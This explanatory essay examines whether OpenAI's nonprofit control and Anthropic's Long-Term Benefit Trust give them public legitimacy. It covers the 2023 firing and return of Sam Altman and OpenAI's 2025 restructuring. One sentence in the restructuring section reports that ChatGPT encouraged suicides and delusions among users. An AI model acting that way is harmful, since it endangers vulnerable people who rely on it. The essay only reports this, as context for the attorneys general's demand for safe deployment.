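# Nonprofit control and public-benefit trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic as claims to public legitimacy

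## What is the legitimacy objection to private AI labs, and how do OpenAI and Anthropic answer it?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American companies that build some of the most capable AI models in the world. Both take money from investors and sell to customers, but neither has the usual arrangement in which shareholders elect the board. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a business in 2019. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of that business, OpenAI Group. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Since 2023 it has had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can elect most of its directors.

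Both companies point to these arrangements when asked why the public should trust them. Some critics raise a legitimacy objection that applies even if the companies can be trusted. They think a private company has no right to hold decisive power, above all military power, because the public did not authorise it and cannot remove those who hold it.

### The argument

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, pressed the objection in March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over limits on the military's use of Claude. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he complained that Anthropic wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to decide what its models are used for, although Amodei is "not elected and not accountable to the public". Such limits, Thompson argued, belong in laws, which an elected Congress passes. Written out in steps,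 the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI may give whoever controls it decisive power, above all military power.
2. Nobody may hold power of that kind unless the public has authorised it and can remove the holder.
3. The public has not authorised any private AI company to hold such power, and it cannot remove the people who run one.
4. So a private AI company may not hold such power.

The whole argument depends on the claim about military power, which is a forecast. Without it, an AI company would need no more of a mandate from voters than a firm that sells accounting software. Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes Thompson at length, including his concession that the models of the day did not rival the US military. Thompson's point is that Amodei himself compares AI to nuclear weapons and predicts that it will become enormously powerful. A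 company whose chief executive makes that forecast cannot easily answer the objection by calling AI an ordinary product.

Smith backs Thompson for a different reason. He observes that an American may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb, because a state cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private force can defeat it. Competition between labs would not help, since several companies with such weapons would be several warlords. This argument for the state's monopoly on force applies to a dictatorship as well as a democracy. A dictator who seized an AI lab would restore the monopoly and leave the public as powerless as before. The legitimacy objection also depends on the claim that the public is the rightful source of power on this scale.

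Amodei acknowledges that the public never chose him. *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports an interview in which the CBS journalist Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied, and he went on to call for regulation. In November 2026 he again insisted that AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes", in a statement that *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes and attacks. Beyond the question of who controls the technology, Lovely objects that nobody voted for building machines to replace people.

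### What makes power legitimate

With the facts about elections conceded, the remaining question is whether decisive power needs the public's authorisation, which philosophers have long disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes authority that people merely obey from authority that carries a right to rule, and surveys rival accounts of where that right comes from. John Locke argued that it comes from consent, and that no one comes under another's political power without agreeing to it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau went further and required citizens to take an active part in justifying the laws. On either view, the demand for public authorisation is close to obvious.

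Other accounts of legitimacy are more favorable to the labs. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham judge laws by whether they make citizens happier, and by that standard a company that used its power well might need no mandate. Plato thought that those who know best should rule, and some modern writers still defend a version of this. Critics such as David Estlund reply that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to command them. Emergencies are a harder case for democrats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter on whether undemocratic decisions can be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the democratic process is failing, and the evidence about what to do is robust enough. An AI lab might plausibly argue that the first two conditions are met, but it would struggle to argue the third, since OpenAI and Anthropic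 disagree about how strict their safeguards should be.

Most of these theories concern states, and they apply to companies only if AI gives them something like a state's power to coerce. For firms as they are now, *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) is a better guide. It defines accountability as a relationship in which some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. It adds that many powerful bodies, including multinational firms, acquired their power without anyone delegating it. An observer who looks for accountability only where power has been delegated will overlook these bodies.

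Between them the two sources support four tests of legitimacy:

- Authorisation: who gave the holder this power?
- Removability: who can take it away?
- Legal constraint: what binds its use?
- Disclosure: what can outsiders see?

Locke's consent theory requires authorisation. Removal is the plainest sanction Grant and Keohane describe. Legal constraint gives courts standards to apply, although courts decide only whether the powerful obeyed the law. Disclosure matters because people need information to judge those in power. It is also the easiest test to pass without giving anything up, since a company could publish every safety test it runs and still have leaders whom no outsider can dismiss. Grant and Keohane warn that transparency achieves little without standards and sanctions.

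### Acting for the public and answering to it

Someone can act for the public without answering to it. They act for the public if its interests guide their decisions, but they answer to it only if it can demand an explanation and penalize them when the explanation is bad. A guardian who manages an orphan's inheritance, for example, acts for the child, but the child cannot dismiss the guardian.

Grant and Keohane give two models of who is entitled to demand accountability: the people affected by decisions (participation) or the people who entrusted the power (delegation). Their delegation model allows for trustees, who use discretion, may defy the wishes of those who appointed them, and can defend an unpopular act by showing that it was within their office's authority and served its purpose. Judges work this way, and few people call them illegitimate for it. So the fact that OpenAI's directors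 and Anthropic's trustees follow their own judgement is not a decisive objection. A stronger objection is that the public never entrusted them with anything, since their powers come from corporate documents that the companies drew up, whereas a judge's come from a constitution and laws.

The article also distinguishes checks and balances from accountability. Checks and balances stop an act in advance by requiring someone else's cooperation, as a presidential veto does. Accountability comes afterwards, through exposure, judgement and punishment, as with impeachment. A nonprofit or trust that can block management is a check on management, but it does not make the company accountable to the public unless the public has some power over the nonprofit or trust.

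It is also unclear which public is meant. Thompson has American voters in mind, while both labs speak of humanity, which has no parliament or courts of its own. Grant and Keohane doubt that a functioning global public exists, and they point out that being affected by a decision cannot be enough to earn a say in it, or everyone who buys petrol would have a say in OPEC's decisions. Control by one democracy doesn't solve the problem for people elsewhere, because democratic governments tend to favour their own citizens over foreigners.

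### Boards, duties and legal forms

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed the usual structure of a corporation. A corporation is a legal person that owns property and signs contracts in its own name. Shareholders supply capital in exchange for shares, but they do not run the company. They elect a board of directors, usually at an annual meeting and with one vote per share, though some classes of shares may carry more votes, fewer votes or none. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the managers. Whoever can elect and remove a majority of directors therefore ultimately controls the company, even if they never give an order.

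Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for a named person or purpose, take proper care over decisions, and not use their position for private gain. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a personal interest in the outcome. The legal forms discussed here differ mainly in whom or what the duty serves and who chooses the people who owe it.

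| Form | Who owns it | What its directors or trustees must serve | Who usually picks them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| Nonprofit corporation | Nobody; insiders may not take its profits | A stated charitable or public purpose | The sitting board, or sometimes members |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders | A balance of shareholders' money, the people affected and a stated public purpose | Shareholders |
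| Purpose trust | Trustees hold its property, with no named beneficiaries | A stated purpose | Whoever the trust document names, often the sitting trustees |

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, a PBC's directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter gives that benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

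That duty to balance does not put the public purpose first or specify how much profit directors should give up for how much safety, so two honest boards could strike quite different balances and both comply. The people affected cannot enforce the duty, because Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over the balance. The duty's main effect is to let directors put other things ahead of profit without breaching their duty to shareholders.

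An ordinary PBC also lets shareholders elect the board, so they can replace directors if they dislike how those directors weigh the public purpose. The OpenAI Foundation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust exist to address this. Each lets people whose duty is to a purpose, rather than to investors, choose most or all of the directors.

### What the labs claim and what critics want

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". When the company finished reorganising in October 2025, the chair of its board argued for the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He wrote that the Foundation remained in control, that the business had the same mission, and that the result was the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry today". He also argued that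 the more the business earned, the more the Foundation, whose stake in it was worth about $130 billion, would have for philanthropy, beginning with medical research and protection against AI's risks.

When it announced a new trustee, Anthropic described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI" (Anthropic, 2026). The company says it created the trust to help ensure that managers balance its goals responsibly. It stresses that the trustees are financially disinterested and expert in fields such as AI safety and national security. This somewhat resembles Plato's view that disinterested experts should rule. The new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, said the trust helps keep decisions about AI "grounded in the broader public interest". Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic.

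Both companies claim to act for the public. Their claims address a real danger, that investors' money will pull a company away from its stated purpose, and Rogelberg quotes Amodei admitting to "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". But neither company lets citizens elect or dismiss its directors or trustees. The closest Taylor's statement comes to public control is his remark that OpenAI changed its plans after nearly a year of talks with the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware.

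The critics are asking for public representation rather than nonprofit control or a public-benefit trust. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) calls for governance that is representative, transparent and accountable, and criticizes both executives and government officials who settle AI policy in private. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

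Altman said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects, "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice." The objection does not depend on Altman being greedy, since it would apply equally to a trustee who owned no shares but weighed the harms and benefits as he does. Insulating a company from investors may even make the problem worse. Grant and Keohane think shareholders are a poor substitute for accountability to outsiders, because shareholders seldom mind conduct that profits the firm at other people's expense. But shareholders who elect a board can remove it, so a company that takes this power from them without giving it to anyone outside answers to fewer people than before.

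So each structure raises two questions. Does it hold when investors, employees and business partners want something its purpose forbids? If it did hold, would the people in charge of it answer to the public?

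## Why did OpenAI's nonprofit board fail to remove Sam Altman in 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board has dismissed a chief executive once. On 17 November 2023 it fired Sam Altman, as it had the legal right to do. By the night of the 21st he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Many of the details became public only in 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but most of the main participants had already testified under oath.

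### The structure from 2015 to 2024

OpenAI's December 2015 certificate of incorporation committed the nonprofit to funding and developing AI technology that would benefit the public. Its directors owed their duty to that purpose and not to any investor. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that normally only a fellow director or the state attorney general could sue them for neglecting that duty.

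Donations fell far short of the cost of computing power. In 2019 the nonprofit, then called OpenAI, Inc., created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell stakes to investors. Employees moved from the nonprofit to one of these subsidiaries and received equity, a share in its future profits. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole group. One subsidiary's partnership agreement required it to put the charitable purpose ahead of the partners' profits, and OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". OpenAI also promised that licences to artificial general intelligence, if it ever built any, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of the investors.

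The profit cap limited investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would get anything their stake earned beyond that. A cap this high has an effect only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in the world. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining" and observed that Microsoft would profit mainly from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not cover. By January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times the company's total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire's report of the trial. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

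Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had some contractual power. The partnership agreement required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, to approve "Major Decisions", and Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of what they had contributed. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners and any merger. The nonprofit's directors still had the power to choose the chief executive.

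### Why the directors acted

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed the majority against Altman.

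Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Toner said that the process began when he confided in her. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report her testimony that the directors were responding to a pattern of behaviour, including Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) covers recorded testimony from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that Altman told different people opposite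 things. Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest.

Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on social media, which shows how little information reached the directors. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that the release was a research preview of existing technology, although he conceded that he had probably not emailed the board about it. McCauley testified that she had joined the board believing that its structure could resist investors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The weak point of that structure was that part-time directors depend on managers for information, and she said the directors had come to doubt what the chief executive told them.

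### 17 to 22 November 2023

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive the next day. She called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was being removed. They told him at noon on Friday, Pacific time, and published a statement that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*). The statement gave no example. Altman testified at trial that he called this "a terrible way to execute it" and that the directors replied that it was too late to stop (Lopatto, 2026, reporting for The Verge). The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers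 then resigned too.

Employees began telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign too. McCauley testified that directors heard that the two men were phoning staff and describing an "evil coup".

Over the weekend Microsoft prepared to hire everyone who left OpenAI. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers to register a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed an internal estimate that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity.

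The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic as a way out of the crisis. Toner and Sutskever both testified to the discussion, and Toner said that making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI was an option "worth considering". Calcalist reports that Sutskever was unenthusiastic. If the directors had gone ahead, four unelected people would have put two leading AI labs under one chief executive. The public had no say in such a merger, though Microsoft did through its contractual veto over major decisions.

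Murati used her two days as interim chief executive to press for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. The same night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and key members of their team. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, then signed a letter threatening to leave as well (Gadinis 2026). Sutskever also signed, and testified that he did so to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

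On Tuesday the 21st the parties settled who would sit on a new board. Altman consulted Microsoft's executives by text message as he negotiated, and GeekWire published the names after the court unsealed them. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and she joined the board the following March. Smith thought Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary, too risky, but Altman accepted him. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board was free to ignore him.

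Early on 22 November, Eastern time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. The new board consisted of Summers, the software executive Bret Taylor as chair, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors who had removed Altman to keep his seat. Altman told the court that he had come back at the board's invitation. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer pressed him on the conditions he had set, including the old board's departure. Microsoft also gained a non-voting board observer, as The Decoder reported on 30 November in *Microsoft's billions can't buy a voting seat on new OpenAI board*, but gave up the position in 2024 under pressure from antitrust regulators.

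### What the outside review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, completing an inquiry, or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board the day the summary was published.

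The directors do not seem to have dismissed Altman to stop a particular product or slow the research. This conflicts with the most common account, in which a cautious board tried to slow a dangerous technology and investors stopped it. Fortune (2023) fairly described who prevailed when it commented, on the day of Altman's return, "Looks like the money won." It also predicted that OpenAI would move further from its safety-first origins.

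The summary warrants some caution because the committee that commissioned the review belonged to a board created by the deal that reinstated Altman, and OpenAI never published the full report. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor's account of it as "simply a breakdown in trust", which leaves open who was at fault. Toner and McCauley were clearer about fault, telling the investigators that deception and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024). The trial testimony supports the review on the cause of the dismissal, since Toner also spoke of honesty and candour, but it is much more critical of Altman than the summary is.

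Trust is also difficult to separate from safety, because a board that cannot rely on its chief executive's reports cannot know whether a model went through its safety checks. At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released one model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had wrongly said that it needed none. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said that if this was true, no board could accept it, even if the model turned out to be harmless. He assumed the allegation was true, so his testimony does not establish it, but his point about oversight holds either way. The directors lost a fight over whether they could get reliable information, which they needed to make sound decisions about safety.

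### Full legal power over a company that could leave

The directors could legally have kept Altman out for as long as they liked. No court reversed the dismissal, and Microsoft never cast a vote. But the company depended on staff, computing power and capital, which the directors did not control.

The board failed mainly because employees threatened to resign. An AI lab's value lies largely in what a few hundred people know how to do, and those people could find work elsewhere within a week. Resigning would ordinarily have cost them their unearned equity, but Microsoft was ready to match it, which made the threat believable. Employees who stayed also stood to lose money. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors, a rare chance to turn their equity into cash, and during the crisis investors were withdrawing from such deals and considering writing their stakes down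 to zero. The sale went through in February 2024, under Altman, and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers, and Altman had said a few months earlier that losing access to them would paralyse its work. Microsoft was also its largest source of capital. Microsoft does not seem to have threatened to cut OpenAI off, and it did not need to, because everyone knew how much OpenAI depended on it. But Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, because it had based its AI strategy on OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for him would have been OpenAI's staff leaving for competitors.

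This left the directors to choose between yielding and running a charity with almost no staff to carry out its mission. How bad the second outcome would have been depends on what the mission requires. If a nonprofit can serve humanity only by building the most advanced AI itself, losing its staff would be a failure. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Sutskever took roughly this view of money, telling the court that without funding "there is no big computer". Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company needed vast computing power for commercial products but not necessarily for its mission. A board that agreed with her could have let the staff leave, so their threat to leave would have had much less force.

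### Amoral drift

The Harvard Law Review chapter describes these events as "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. In their original model of companies with many small shareholders, a bidder offers a high price for a company that avoids pollution, planning to make it more profitable by polluting. Each shareholder may dislike the plan, but a single holding won't decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee this start polluting first to keep their jobs. Many directors also believe, wrongly, that the law requires them to maximise shareholders' profit. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

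*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this remedy was aimed at the wrong people. AI start-ups cannot afford to pay scarce engineers and cloud providers entirely in cash, so they pay partly in equity. These recipients, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or servers. An ordinary salaried employee has reason to prefer a cautious, stable employer, but one with millions in unsold shares gains more from a risky strategy that pays off. On this view, the board had protected itself against investors, but its own employees and its supplier defeated it.

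Court records contain evidence that OpenAI was drifting toward commercial goals well before the crisis, while the nonprofit's board had complete formal control. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Murati's 2022 notes, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told staff they must reach to secure Microsoft's next investment.

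The theory is less convincing as an explanation of the five days themselves, and the chapter describes its account of them as speculation. Employees may have wanted Altman back because they stood to lose a lot of money. They may also have liked him, distrusted directors they hardly knew, or feared for work they believed in. The theory also separates shareholders from stakeholders too sharply to fit Microsoft, which was both OpenAI's dominant investor and its supplier.

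The weaknesses in the chapter's proposed repairs show how hard the problem is to fix. One proposal is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But such awards usually pay out over three years, some dangers may take far longer to appear, and someone trustworthy has to measure whether the goals are met. Another is to pay staff and suppliers with cash raised through bonds that penalise the company for abandoning its purpose, but few investors with enough money would buy them. The chapter ends by advising citizens who take the risks seriously not to leave the matter to private arrangements.

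### Or a badly handled dismissal

A simpler explanation is that the board had a reasonable case and presented it badly. It gave the staff one vague sentence, so they had to choose sides without hearing the case that four witnesses later made under oath. Nadella, who called the affair "amateur city", testified that he never got a specific reason beyond that sentence. Murati had supplied some of the directors' evidence but would not explain her part in the decision to her own team. Toner said in a deposition, quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Sutskever deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing of the staff revolt. WilmerHale's lawyers concluded that the directors had not foreseen the instability.

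The two explanations overlap. The directors had an obvious reason for secrecy, since a chief executive with a week's notice could have rallied the same employees and the same investor before the vote. But a board that has to surprise its own company to act is already weak. The Harvard chapter also suggests that directors who had no shareholders to answer to and took no part in daily work were poorly placed to anticipate how staff would react.

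Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. If employees with large stakes signed the letter much more readily than recent hires with little to lose, that would suggest money was the motive. Nearly everyone signed, so when people signed would probably be more informative than how many did. Private messages from that weekend could show whether people were discussing the share sale or asking what Altman had done. It would also help to know whether employees who have since read Sutskever's memo and heard Murati's testimony would still have signed. Microsoft's internal discussions matter too, because if Microsoft mainly wanted to keep the team together, it might have accepted a new chief executive whom the team accepted.

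The public evidence suggests that the revolt spread so fast because the board was poorly prepared, and that the directors could not outlast it because they depended on employees and investors. Microsoft did not start the revolt, since employees were promising to resign before Nadella publicly offered them jobs, but his offer made leaving much safer. A board with a documented case and Murati firmly on its side might well have won in November 2023, but it would still have needed the consent of people whose wealth depended on the company's growth.

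## What did OpenAI's nonprofit keep and lose in the 2025 restructuring?

After Altman returned in 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled a business that needed more and more outside investment. In 2024 OpenAI's leaders tried to end that control, and in October 2025 they settled for a compromise with two state attorneys general. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business and can stop it from releasing a model. But it lost its right to all the profits above investors' caps, and the directors of the business now have to put the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security issues.

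### From giving up control to keeping it

News broke in September 2024 that Altman planned to take control away from the nonprofit's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Investors were also pushing for this change. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised late that year would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional business without profit caps, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* recounts that by May 2025, investors in the last two funding rounds could reportedly claw back $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its deadlines for shedding nonprofit control.

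OpenAI published its restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot*, the nonprofit would give up control over the technology in exchange for tens of billions of dollars. It would have become a charity with a minority stake in the PBC.

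In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and OpenAI dismissed the bid as an attempt to disrupt its fundraising. By then OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board to fend off hostile bids, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025). The Foundation eventually received rights of this kind, which can keep a company faithful to its mission but also protect the nonprofit's board members from anyone who might want to replace them.

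Two groups appealed to the attorneys general that April. On the 9th, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the restructuring, have the nonprofit's assets properly valued, and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees, legal experts and other nonprofits wrote to both Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, under the name Not For Private Gain. Their *An Open Letter* mainly argued that OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits humanity, and that it builds AGI only in pursuit of that purpose. It concluded that control over how AGI is built was part of the charitable purpose, and that directors who gave it up would breach their duty. If that is right, no endowment for hospitals or schools could make up for losing that control.

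OpenAI reversed course on 5 May and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that OpenAI would drop the profit caps, which was bad for the nonprofit's finances, and move to a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

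Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers answered the 9 April petition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They told Bonta that the petitioners were attacking a plan that no longer existed, since the nonprofit was neither selling the business nor turning into a company. The response said that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its stakes in the business, and that nobody had diverted those to private use. It also said that a charity with a profitable subsidiary was not unusual, since the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. The lawyers called the claim that employees had supported Altman in 2023 for the money "outrageous".

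Much of the letter portrays the critics as repeating Musk's arguments, which doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. More informatively, it confirms that the new company's directors would have a PBC's duty to balance the mission against other interests. Not For Private Gain had objected to this three days earlier. The old operating agreement put the mission first, but a PBC's directors don't have to do so unless its certificate of incorporation requires it.

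The attorneys general took up part of that objection in the negotiations that followed. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and delusions, they also wrote to OpenAI's board that "the recent deaths are unacceptable" and that the company's charitable mission obliged it to deploy AI safely, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, by Garrison Lovely. California signed a memorandum with OpenAI on 27 October, and Delaware issued its statement of no objection the next day, when the restructuring took effect. Musk's lawsuit could still have undone the restructuring, but Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) reports that he lost in May 2026.

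Microsoft's consent also mattered because its contract had given it a say over changes to OpenAI's structure. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Under the earlier deal, Microsoft would have lost that access if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. OpenAI also committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

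Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with both the old structure and the December 2024 plan. The main differences are these:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit's board ran it | The company's own board | The company's own board, appointed by the Foundation |
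| Priority of the mission | Ahead of profit in everything | At best, balanced against profit | Ahead of profit in safety and security, otherwise balanced |
| Profits above the caps | To the nonprofit | No commitment | Shared among all stockholders |
| Say over AGI | Reserved to the nonprofit | None | Only through safety powers and the choice of directors |
| Nonprofit's own stake | About 2%, as reported in 2023 | About $30 billion, as reported | 26%, about $130 billion, and a warrant |

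Many news reports in 2025 compared the deal with the December plan, shown in the middle column, and described it as a win for the nonprofit. Compared with the first column, it looks like a defeat. The first column is the better baseline for judging whether OpenAI's structure withstood commercial pressure, because it shows what OpenAI had promised when it first took investors' money.

### Who can appoint and remove the directors

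The Foundation owns ordinary stock in OpenAI Group that entitles it to 26% of the company's value. Current and former employees and investors other than Microsoft hold 47%. The Foundation also holds Class N stock, which lets it appoint the Group's directors. Because that right comes from the Class N stock, the Foundation would keep it even if the Group issued enough new shares to shrink its 26% stake to 10%.

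The Foundation shares the power to remove the Group's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors but only "the power and authority" to remove them, and OpenAI's May letter drew the same distinction. The Group's certificate of incorporation also allows shareholders to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although Obsolete and Transformer both reported that only the Foundation could. Not For Private Gain notes that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

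This threat is limited, at least for now. If every share carries one vote, shareholders who wanted to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition would need about 90% of all the shares it does not own. Microsoft could block the removal by voting no or abstaining. Even if the shareholders succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement. But OpenAI needs so much capital that it will keep issuing stock. If the Foundation's share fell to 15%, its opponents would need only 78% of the rest. Directors who know that investors can remove them may also start paying more attention to investors well before any vote.

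Firing the chief executive has also become harder. In 2023, a majority of the nonprofit's board was enough to fire Altman. OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws require a two-thirds vote of the Group's non-employee directors, according to an analysis by David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). If the directors refused, the Foundation could replace them, but that would take longer and give the staff, Microsoft and Altman time to respond.

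The Foundation could also give up its control, because the memorandum lets its board decide when, "if ever", to relinquish the Class N stock. The Foundation's power to choose directors and its right to approve major changes last only while it holds that stock. Relinquishing it would probably count as a change of control, which the Foundation must report to California's attorney general in advance. The Foundation's power is therefore secure against outsiders but much less so against its own directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the Group's board.

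### What the attorneys general required

The most important condition is a clause in the Group's certificate of incorporation. When the Group's directors deal with "safety and security issues", they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. Suppose a model is ready for sale except for its safety tests, and each month of delay would cost $1 billion in revenue. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh that loss against the danger, but the Group's directors may not consider it. The Group cannot amend this clause without the Foundation's written approval.

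The rule is less strict than it looks, because directors can often restate a commercial reason as a reason about the mission. OpenAI's charter says that to be effective the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Directors who believe this could argue that delay would let a less careful rival get ahead, which would be bad for humanity as well as for revenue. The rule would not stop them, but it would require them to argue from the public's interest, and a court or an attorney general could then ask whether they believed their own argument.

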